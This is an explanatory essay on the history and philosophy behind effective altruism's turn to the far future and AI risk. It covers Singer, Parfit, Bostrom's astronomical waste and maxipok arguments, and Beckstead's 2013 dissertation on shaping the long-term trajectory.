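# How effective altruism came to prioritise the far future and AI risk

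## What is effective altruism, and how does it choose causes?

Effective altruism is a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then try to act on what they find. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and a circle of donors who worked in finance. The article *History of effective altruism* on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board, lists the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality" as one precursor. Singer wrote it partly in response to a famine in Bangladesh, and argued that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so, however far away the victims live.

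In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill recalls that he and sixteen others democratically chose the name on 3 December 2011, while setting up a charity in Oxford. He divides effective altruism into an intellectual project and a practical one. The intellectual project is to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and the practical project is to use the answers to improve the world. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

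This definition requires people to compare every possible use of their money or time, but it doesn't set how much they must give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% wanted the definition to leave out any demand for sacrifice.

People disagree about what sort of evidence should count in that comparison. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes the founding question as how people with means can have the greatest quantifiable impact. MacAskill rejects the narrower reading on which only randomised trials count. He points out that no trial can measure the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries, and he wants the project to include such questions, using theoretical models and careful argument where data are unavailable. Accepting these methods mattered later, because a movement that trusted only trials could hardly have come to prioritise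 the far future.

### The early organisations

According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, the organisation began with eight friends in the finance industry who wanted to know where to donate. They found that almost nobody published useful information about whether charities' work succeeded, and the private foundations they asked refused to share what they had learned. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began evaluating charities full-time.

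Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by Singer, decided in 2009 to give away a large share of his income, and found that friends and colleagues were interested in doing the same. According to Giving What We Can's *Our history*, he and his wife, Bernadette Young, launched the organisation with MacAskill that November. Members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think are most cost-effective. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million, an average of about $330,000 each.

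80,000 Hours applies the same thinking to careers. It is named after the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. When Ben Todd and MacAskill lectured on careers in February 2011, some listeners decided to abandon their career plans, which surprised both speakers. According to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, the group strongly emphasised "earning to give" in its first years, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 it favoured direct work in research, advocacy and policy.

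In December 2011, the charity that served as the legal umbrella for these two Oxford groups needed a name, and it became the Centre for Effective Altruism. The founders expected the name to appear only on paperwork and had not planned for it to become the name of a movement. The centre's *Our history* records that its role then grew, with the EA Global conferences beginning in 2015.

The Future of Humanity Institute is older than all of these and had nothing to do with charity evaluation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 to study what its members called big-picture questions for human civilisation. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers, shows that AI did not dominate the early years. The first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI was one of several topics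 at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. AI became a major focus only around 2010 and 2011, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk and found that the chapter on AI was growing too large. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.) The university closed the institute in April 2024, after years of friction between the institute and the Faculty of Philosophy.

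Two quite different enterprises thus grew up in the same city, and some people, most clearly Ord, worked in both. In 2006, three years before he launched Giving What We Can, he and Bostrom published a paper on human enhancement, and in 2013 he published one on cost-effectiveness in global health. The Future of Humanity Institute lists both among its publications.

### From charities to causes

Comparing two charities is fairly easy when they have the same goal. If both hand out bed nets to prevent malaria, an evaluator can estimate how much each spends per child protected. But the evaluator has already assumed that malaria is the right problem to work on. A "cause area" is a broad problem, such as global health or AI risk, that donors and workers choose before they choose projects.

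GiveWell faced the question of how to choose between causes early on, because its founders were looking at both disease in Africa and education in the United States. The question is even harder to avoid in career advice. A donor can switch charities next year, but a graduate deciding whether to train as an epidemiologist or a computer scientist is more or less choosing which problem to work on.

An early *EA Handbook* has one part on charity evaluation and another on "cause selection". The second opens with a GiveWell piece, "Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas", which makes a modest argument for one cause over another. "Preventing Human Extinction", by Nick Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage, comes two chapters later, followed by Singer's chapter on speciesism, the neglect of animals' interests.

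Large sums soon depended on how effective altruists chose causes. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, according to its *About Us* page. It began as a GiveWell project called GiveWell Labs, became a separate organisation in June 2017, and now operates as Coefficient Giving.

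Cost per child protected can't be used to compare malaria with human extinction, so ranking causes requires another measure. Effective altruists usually assess a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. Outsiders have noticed that the results depend heavily on the people making these assessments. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared the movement's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They argue that claims to scientific and technological expertise are central to how effective altruists understand and justify what their philanthropy achieves.

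By 2013 the movement had several answers at once. On 8 July, a week after a summit that brought its main groups together, Muehlhauser (2013), in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, set out the causes its members worked on, in rough order of size and visibility:

- Poverty reduction, in a broad sense that took in health and education. GiveWell was the leading group, and its recommended charities at the time were the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative.
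- "Meta" effective altruism, meaning work to spread the ideas, train people and decide between causes. 80,000 Hours belonged here.
- The far future, chiefly through efforts to reduce existential risk.
- Animal suffering, for which he knew of only one organisation of the movement's own, Effective Animal Activism.

AI had no entry of its own, but the reasoning behind the third entry was already in place. Muehlhauser wrote that many effective altruists value future people roughly as much as people alive now, and so think that nearly all potential value lies in the enormous numbers who could live later. He also noted a dissent within the movement from Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano, who had argued that even if this were true, work on nearer goals such as poverty might be more likely to secure that value.

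### Expected value, time and people who do not yet exist

The case for the far future depends on how one treats probability, time and population, and each can be shown with small numbers.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Suppose one grant is certain to save five lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so somebody who maximises expected value will choose it, despite the 99% chance that it will save nobody.

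*The Long-Term Future*, an introductory article on the movement's main website, applies the same rule to civilisation. It assumes a 1% chance that civilisation lasts the billion years or so for which the Earth stays habitable and, if it does, a further 1% chance that people settle space and survive for up to 100 trillion years. One chance in 10,000 of 100 trillion years comes to 10 billion expected years. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would then add between 1,000 and 10,000 expected years. By comparison, ending all war might make the present century about twice as good, a gain worth 100 years.

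The result depends on the two 1% figures, which are assumptions. To allow for this, the article cuts the gain to 100 expected years, which would still make a one-in-a-million reduction as valuable as ending war. It also gives two reasons for caution. A risk-averse donor may reasonably prefer a smaller but more certain good, and when a speculative estimate is far above what causes usually achieve, part of the gap is probably error.

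The calculation also treats a year of civilisation in the remote future as equal to a year now. Somebody who applies pure time discounting would reject this, giving a harm or benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Discounting for other reasons, such as the chance that a benefit never arrives, is compatible with caring equally about people at every date. At a pure discount rate of 5% a year, an injury a century from now counts about 1/131 as much as an identical injury today (1.05^100 ≈ 131). At that rate, an endless run of equally good years, starting with this one, is worth only 21 times as much as this year alone.

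*The Long-Term Future* borrows a test case from 80,000 Hours, a choice between sparing one person from suffering next year and sparing 100 people the same suffering in 100 years. According to the article, most people would help the 100. Someone who strictly discounted future suffering by 5% a year would help the one person instead, because the 100 people would together count for about 0.76 of a present person, and the one person next year for 0.95. This is a fair reason to doubt that people really discount suffering this way, whatever rate they might accept for money.

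Outcomes are harder to compare when they contain different numbers of people. For example, ten people might each have a life worth 50 units of wellbeing. One policy raises each life to 60. Another leaves those lives at 50 and creates ten more people, also at 50. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everybody's wellbeing, the second policy is better, by 1,000 units to 600. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's goodness depends on how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating happy people adds little or nothing and the first policy is better.

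The total view and the person-affecting view differ greatly on how bad extinction would be. On both views, the deaths of everyone alive at the time count as a harm. The total view adds the loss of every later life that would have been worth living, and such lives make up nearly all of the 10 billion expected years. On a person-affecting view, there is no further harm if those later people never exist.

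Person-affecting views have their own difficulty, known as the non-identity problem. A government's policies affect who meets and marries whom, and therefore which children are born. If a reckless policy leaves people badly off in two centuries, but those people would never have existed without it, the policy seems to have harmed none of them. Many find that hard to believe and take it as a reason to judge outcomes impersonally.

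A person can accept MacAskill's whole definition of effective altruism and still reject the argument that extinction is uniquely bad because of the people who would never live. MacAskill spells out impartiality only for worlds that contain exactly the same individuals, which leaves open how to compare worlds with different numbers of people.

### The puzzle of AI

MacAskill's list of the movement's achievements in 2016 included bed nets that protected 6.5 million children from malaria, 360 million hens spared from cages, and support for making technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research. That year, 80,000 Hours began to rank the transition to powerful AI as its top problem, and in early 2025 it shifted its strategy further towards that problem. The worry is AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes an existential or global catastrophe through loss of control, misuse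 or conflict.

The movement's public image has also shifted towards AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell's charities, but complains that it is now famous for saying AI will kill everyone, a view that many of its members do not share. Olessa-Daragon and Mekkaoui (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, introduce an interview by asking how a method for evaluating anti-poverty policy ended up serving the giants of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes nearly the opposite charge, accusing organisations with ties to the movement of pushing for tougher AI regulation (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

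In the same article, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. The movement, which first became known for bed nets, came to put AI first in its arguments and career advice while most of its money still went to the world's poor.

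## Why did Bostrom argue that reducing existential risk should come first?

The idea that human extinction would be far worse than almost any other disaster is older than effective altruism. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gave its best-known statement in *Reasons and Persons*, where he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody.

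Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to think the opposite, which is the natural answer if you count deaths. In a world of eight billion people, going from peace to the first war adds 7.92 billion deaths, and going from the first war to the second adds another 80 million.

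His reason was the time that would be lost. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole possible history lasted a day, he wrote, the part so far would last a fraction of a second. For a civilisation 5,000 years old, that is about 0.4 seconds. His comparison of the two wars assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild. If they never did, the two wars would be much closer to equally bad.

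Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast loss of possible happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. Its members care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they would say that the highest achievements in these areas are still to come.

Parfit had no finished theory behind this judgement. Classical utilitarianism implies what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. He looked for a theory that avoided this and solved the non-identity problem, but admitted he had failed to find one. He also did not try to calculate how much value would be lost if humanity went extinct.

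### The cost of waiting

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the energy that stars give off and nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives, so each year of delay before people spread through space means that some of those lives never happen.

One earlier estimate put the loss at 10^46 lives or more per century. Bostrom thought this too generous, because it assumed that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He made his own estimate in four steps:

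- The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars.
- With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could get about 10^42 computer operations per second out of each star, or 10^55 from all of them.
- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer, so that much computing could run 10^55 / 10^17 = 10^38 simulated minds at once.
- If each of those minds lives for about a century, every century of delay costs about 10^38 lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, which makes the loss about 10^29 lives per second.

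The estimate based on simulated minds works only if such minds have experiences. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* states the assumption: the morally relevant properties of a brain depend on how it functions, whatever it is made of. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom also gives a biological version. If about 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion lives. The two population estimates differ by a factor of 10^15. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

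So far the argument seems to favour haste, because settling space even one second sooner would add more lives than any ordinary charity could save. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) describe the field's first phase as transhumanist and techno-utopian, meaning that its founders hoped technology would carry people past their biological limits. That hope is visible in Bostrom's argument, which presents slow technological progress as the first thing to worry about.

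### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argued that extinction would permanently prevent the settlement of space, while a delay would only postpone it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could hardly change the date of settlement by more than years or decades, so any delay they could prevent would be short by comparison.

If a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years, settling it a year late would lose one billionth of the total. Raising the probability of ever settling it by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total in expectation, as much as 10 million years of delay would lose. Bostrom puts the equivalent delay at over 10 million years because galaxies last for several billion years.

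The EA Forum article reaches a similar result from the age of the universe. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it probably loses no more than about one part in 10 billion of its usable value each year. A decade's delay would then lose about a billionth of that value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe during the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much. Although delay loses 10^29 lives per second, that is a tiny share of what remains.

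Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He added that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on the date. The second claim is slightly too strong, because by the same arithmetic, a reduction in risk of less than one in a billion wouldn't justify a year's delay. But this exception probably affects few real decisions.

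Putting safety first doesn't mean opposing technology, since people will never leave the Earth without it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already proposed "differential technological development", or holding back dangerous technologies while hastening the ones that protect against them. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He listed superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies worth having early. He thought that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help with the other risks.

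The case for speeding up progress in general has since become weaker. In Bostrom's calculation, an earlier start is pure gain because nothing people do changes when the stars burn out. But Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that if faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, speeding everything up may do no good or may do harm. Ord suggests either learning more about that connection or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, which is close to what Bostrom proposed in 2002.

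Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of delay, but later writers usually mean the value lost if humanity dies out or its expansion fails. In 2012, for example, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote of the expected astronomical waste from an asteroid that wiped everybody out. The EA Forum article suggests "astronomical stakes" for this later meaning. The looser usage is slightly odd, because it names the argument for safety after a cost that Bostrom considered less important than safety.

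### If only living people count

The argument up to this point depends on the total view. Bostrom also asked what would follow on a person-affecting view.

First he supposed that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. Extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. He considered that a terrible disaster on broadly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, reducing existential risk is very important but does not outweigh everything else, and people should work where they are best placed to help. Someone could accept this and still give to malaria charities.

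He then dropped the supposition. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing within the lifetimes of some people now alive. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, he thought it unwarranted to give such a breakthrough a probability below about 1%. If it would let somebody live for a billion years, a 1% chance of it is worth 10 million expected years of life, compared with the 40 or so lost in an ordinary death.

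The calculation assumes that a person's billionth year is worth about as much as the fortieth. Bostrom acknowledged the difficulty, remarking that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thought extra years and greater mental powers might hold their value better than extra wealth does.

If people alive now could live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to want it quickly. On this view, humanity needs to reach the stars while people alive now are still living. Safety always takes priority over speed on the total view, but a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everybody dies at once.

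More than twenty years later, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applied this side of the argument to AI. Bostrom assumed that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With a successful superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these figures, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone immediately was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

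That compares launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom allowed for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay was usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk was very high and safety work was slow. He left the impersonal analysis, which counts future generations, for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, replying to the paper, called its exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The emphasis had changed, but Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed. In these two papers, the total view could justify waiting millions of years, while the person-affecting view seldom justifies waiting more than a decade.

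### Maxipok and the 2013 figures

Bostrom had proposed a practical rule, which he called maxipok, in the 2002 paper that defined and classified existential risks. The rule is to make an "okay outcome" as likely as possible, where an okay outcome is any future without an existential disaster. He presented it as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims as well. He hoped it would steer them away from what he called feel-good projects. Existential risks don't yet cause anyone to suffer, so working on them is less satisfying than working on other good causes.

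Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can remove existential risk completely, so the worst case for every option is imminent extinction. Somebody who followed maximin would therefore act as if extinction were imminent, and might as well enjoy the time left.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated the rule with new figures, this time beginning with the Earth alone. If a billion people can live here sustainably for a billion years, that makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

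He then considered reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, this is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8, which multiplied by 10^16 lives gives 10^8, or a hundred million lives. That is nearly 300 times the roughly 340,000 lives that Olvera credits to GiveWell's charities.

Bostrom also gave larger estimates, of 10^34 years of biological human life across the reachable universe and 10^54 years for minds that run on computers. At a hundred years per life, the same reduction in risk is worth:

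| Future | Possible lives | Value of a 10^-8 reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10^16 | 10^8 lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10^32 | 10^24 lives |
| Minds that run on computers | 10^52 | 10^44 lives |

Bostrom went further for the largest future he considered, which he estimated at 10^52 lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, but his own inputs give 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30. The printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, though correcting it doesn't change his conclusion.

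The figures also affect how one judges ordinary charity. Bostrom suggested that if somebody saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly matter more than the lives saved. On that reasoning, even the case for bed nets would depend mostly on how they affect existential risk.

The figure of a hundred million lives applies only if the reduction is in the total risk over the whole billion years. If only this century becomes safer and later centuries stay dangerous, the gain is smaller, and critics have since attacked the figure on this point.

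### What the result depends on

Bostrom's main assumptions, which he stated openly, were that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or on whether the person already exists.

The second of these, aggregation, turns a large number of people into a large amount of value. If the value of extra people levelled off at some point, 10^52 lives might be hardly better than 10^16. In 2003 Bostrom argued that the adding up need not be perfect, so long as some significant part of what is good keeps growing with the number of people.

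Bostrom also said that his conclusion could still hold with some discounting of the future. That is plausible for the size of the loss, since 10^38 lives could be discounted heavily and still be a very large number. But discounting greatly weakens the case for accepting long delays in exchange for safety. At a pure discount rate of 5% a year, each year of delay takes nearly 5% off the value of everything that follows. If survival were otherwise almost certain, raising its probability by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about two and a half months. Even at 0.1% a year, it would justify a delay of about ten years, far less than his figure of 10 million.

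The argument also assumes that future lives would be good. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, because most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle the galaxy could presumably provide decent conditions. But such a civilisation might not provide them. In 2013 he allowed for this by defining existential catastrophe to include some futures in which civilisation survives, such as one in which machines without consciousness replace people. Maxipok then works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) disputes that they are.

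People who reject these assumptions may still want to prevent extinction. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, and suggests we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Like the view of Parfit's second group, this gives a reason to care about survival that doesn't depend on any multiplication. It doesn't show that survival should outrank every other cause, and Bostrom accepts that how much priority it deserves may vary substantially between moral theories. He also notes unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small probabilities, which are serious for his argument because it multiplies very small probabilities by very large numbers.

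Finally, somebody must be able to change the odds. The arithmetic gives the value of a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk, but a donor can't use it to work out how to achieve that reduction, or whether a particular grant has done so. Bostrom wrote that the problem of minimising existential risk "has no known solution". He also warned that people could use speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that badly judged efforts of this kind could easily increase the risk.

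## What did Beckstead's 2013 dissertation add to the argument?

Bostrom stated his assumptions openly, but in short papers that left little room to defend them. In his doctoral dissertation in philosophy at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) defended similar assumptions at length and changed the conclusion. He also had ties to both of the Oxford enterprises. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser (2013) introduced him as having directed research at Giving What We Can, worked for a summer at GiveWell, sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and recently joined the Future of Humanity Institute.

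Beckstead's main thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is how people's actions affect the general path their descendants follow over millions, billions or trillions of years. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* cites the dissertation's opening pages as an early source for the view now called strong longtermism.

Beckstead was much less sure of this than the dissertation's title suggests. "I don't have great confidence in my thesis," he wrote, and he called the supporting arguments highly speculative. But he thought the thesis could well be true, and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. He also limited it to good and bad consequences for the world, so it doesn't settle how much people today must sacrifice for later generations, or how that duty compares with what they owe their families.

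### The argument in five steps

Beckstead called his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument":

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things people could do would change how their descendants develop, and by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the future is worth that much and people can affect it by that much, then doing what is best for its general path matters most.
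5. So doing what is best for that path matters most.

Making the future one millionth better in expectation would be enough to satisfy the third step. "Humanity" includes any valuable successors, whether or not they belong to our species. Most of the dissertation is about the second and fourth steps, which depend on philosophical assumptions as well as facts.

Bostrom had counted lives. Beckstead instead divided history into long periods, such as centuries, and asked how much each one adds to the value of the whole. He left it largely open what makes a century go well, so a reader who cares about justice or the arts can use the method as easily as one who cares only about happiness. He needed four assumptions to make it work:

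| Assumption | What it claims | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | A period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one | Strict person-affecting views |
| Period Independence | By and large, how much a period adds to history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods | Views on which later good periods count for less, or on which the average across periods matters |
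| Temporal Impartiality | A period's value doesn't depend on when it happens | Pure time discounting |
| Risk Neutrality | An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value | Preferring a smaller good because it is more certain |

Beckstead's argument depends mostly on Period Independence. Under this assumption, a good century doesn't count for less because other good centuries came before it, though one century can still cause the next to go better. Beckstead imagined world leaders who decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, to pay for a system that deflects asteroids. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by a vast and happy civilisation, now out of reach. If good periods counted for less once there had been many of them, the leaders would have a reason to think the system much less important. Beckstead found that unreasonable, because the ancient civilisation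 doesn't affect what an asteroid would destroy.

These assumptions don't commit Beckstead to the Repugnant Conclusion that troubled Parfit. For example, someone could accept them and hold that a life adds value only if it goes better than some threshold. The value of many excellent centuries would then still add up, but centuries of barely worthwhile lives would add nothing.

### Ten billion expected years

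Beckstead thought it overconfident to go below the two probabilities that *The Long-Term Future* also uses, 1% for surviving a billion years and a further 1% for settling space and lasting 100 trillion:

1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

(The dissertation misprints 100 trillion as 10 trillion where it first gives this sum, but has the right figure later.)

Ten billion years is 100 million centuries. If future centuries are on average as good as the last one, the expected future is worth 100 million times as much as that century. A one-in-a-million cut in existential risk would then add 10,000 expected years, at least 100 times the gain from making the present century twice as good. This comparison leaves out any indirect effects that a better century would have on later ones.

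Beckstead thought that humanity as a whole could manage a reduction of that size. One of his examples was asteroids. The chance that one 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in a given century is about one in a million, and astronomers have reduced the danger by tracking nearly all the large ones nearby. He also mentioned smaller nuclear arsenals, disease surveillance and underground bunkers.

The two 1% figures are Beckstead's judgements about reasonable betting odds, and he admitted that any specific number would be arbitrary. If each were 0.1% instead, the expected future would shrink to about 100 million years, and the same reduction in risk would add only about 100 years, which is no better than making this century twice as good.

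### Why Beckstead did not adopt maxipok

At this point in the argument, Bostrom had recommended maxipok, the rule of making an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Beckstead did not adopt the rule, and his reason relies on a distinction between three kinds of benefit.

Beckstead called the fairly immediate and predictable gains from an action "proximate benefits". If a doctor cures a child's blindness, for example, the proximate benefit is the child's better life. The child may also grow up to be a more productive worker, so that the economy grows a little faster and some inventions arrive a little sooner. Beckstead called this "speeding up development", which moves the world more quickly along its existing path, and distinguished it from a "trajectory change", which alters the path itself.

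Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, because somebody else would have invented one later. The United States Constitution was a trajectory change, because the men who wrote it could easily have written a different one, it still affects what the government does, and it is hard to amend. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme case of a trajectory change.

Beckstead argued that smaller trajectory changes could be as valuable as preventing catastrophe. A lasting improvement in values or political systems might make the future one millionth better. That would be worth as much as a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of losing the future entirely, and it might be easier to achieve. He therefore replaced maxipok with the more general rule of producing good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an undated outline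 of the dissertation, he had made reducing existential risk the top global priority.

Beckstead still thought that, in practice, reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive option. It works even if people know very little about what the far future will be like, and neither markets nor governments have much incentive to do it. Smaller trajectory changes are harder to plan because their lasting effects are hard to predict. He pointed out that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life.

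Beckstead's argument is not specific to AI. He listed the main threats to civilisation as climate change, bioterrorism, nuclear war and "dangerous future technologies". In an online comment, he recommended thinking about AI mainly as something that could lock in a particular course for technology and culture, rather than as a global catastrophic risk. On this view, AI matters for civilisation's long-term trajectory even if nobody expects it to kill everyone.

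### Broad and targeted approaches

Beckstead also distinguished between broad and targeted ways of shaping the far future. Deflecting an asteroid is highly targeted. Improving education for talented young people is very broad, and relies on "ripple effects", indirect consequences that spread from person to person and nobody can foresee in detail. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between.

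The more targeted the best opportunities are, the more Beckstead's argument changes what altruists should do. If the best opportunities are broad, ordinary good works may already achieve much of what altruists could do for the far future. Beckstead said nobody knew whether the best opportunities were targeted or broad.

Beckstead gave a speculative calculation to show that ripple effects could be large. He supposed that over the next century there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this causes extinction. If faster progress took humanity through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, it might cut the risk by 1%. Multiplying the four figures gives a 10^-8 reduction in the probability of extinction, which adds 100 expected years of civilisation. He accepted that someone could produce an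 equally plausible calculation in which faster progress shortens civilisation's expected future by 100 years, but he thought the effects were unlikely to cancel out exactly.

### Saving lives in rich and poor countries

The most criticised passage in the dissertation comes from this discussion of ripple effects. Beckstead was asking how the importance of different causes would change if their effects on the far future mattered most. He said he now considered reducing suffering on factory farms much less important, relative to other things, than he used to. He also wrote that saving a life is about equally important everywhere by ordinary humanitarian standards. But because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, it now seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things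 being equal.

Émile Torres, who co-wrote the history of existential risk studies mentioned earlier, quoted three sentences of this in an article for *Current Affairs*. Some effective altruists were also troubled, and one argued for a strong norm against reasoning that would shift resources away from the people who are worst off.

Defenders of the passage pointed to the words "other things being equal". Other things are far from equal, because saving a life costs orders of magnitude more in a rich country. If it costs 100 times as much, a donor should prefer it only if the ripple effects make it more than 100 times as valuable, and Beckstead didn't suggest a difference anywhere near that large. Defenders also noted that he was comparing the indirect effects of saving people, not saying that some people's lives are worth less in themselves.

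This is a good answer to the charge that the passage tells donors to abandon the poor, but a weaker one to people who object to ranking rescues by economic productivity at all, since the ranking would still apply whenever the costs were equal. The passage also fits badly with the rest of the dissertation. More innovation mainly speeds up development, which Beckstead ranked below trajectory changes, and he conceded that faster development could increase existential risk as well as reduce it. One effective altruist added that inequality may make societies unstable, which would be a harmful ripple effect of favouring rich countries. So even on his own terms, Beckstead had not justified the words "substantially more important".

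### Do extra people and extra centuries count?

On strict person-affecting views, creating happy people adds no value, so Additionality fails. Beckstead replied with a case he called Voluntary Extinction, in which everyone alive freely decides not to have children, nobody is upset about it, everybody ends up slightly better off, and humanity dies out. On these views nothing has gone wrong, which he found very hard to believe.

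Many people with such views want to add that creating a miserable person is bad, even though creating a happy one isn't good. Beckstead argued that this addition makes their position less plausible. If only the bad lives count, extinction would be better than a future in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a very small percentage have a disease so painful that their lives are not worth living.

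Beckstead's own view also faces a difficult case. A philanthropist could either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they wouldn't otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else in a good life, so if extra people count fully, paying for the births seems better. Beckstead admitted that this conclusion is hard to accept, but he found it easier to accept than the extinction cases.

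A moderate person-affecting view gives extra people some weight, but less than other people. Beckstead wrote that even with a weight of 1%, shaping the far future would be very important. It would no longer be overwhelmingly important on his minimum figures, though, because 1% of 10,000 years is 100 years, the same as doubling the value of this century.

The far future can still be important on some person-affecting views. Mogensen argues in *What does the future ask of us?* that, given some further assumptions, it can matter overwhelmingly even if creating happy people isn't good in itself. Miserable future lives would still count as bad, and there could be very many of them.

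Others object to Period Independence. They may think that additional good centuries eventually add less and less value, and that the total can never pass some upper limit. Beckstead asked them to imagine that our descendants flourish for 100 trillion years and then discover that they could flourish for another 10^80 years. If the total value has already reached the limit, the discovery hardly matters, which he again found very hard to believe.

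Beckstead acknowledged that intuition doesn't always favour his view. An extra billion years of civilisation seems much more important after the first billion years than after 100 trillion. He suspected that this intuition came from a mistake about proportions. In an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. He said more tests were needed to find out whether the same mistake explains the intuition about civilisation.

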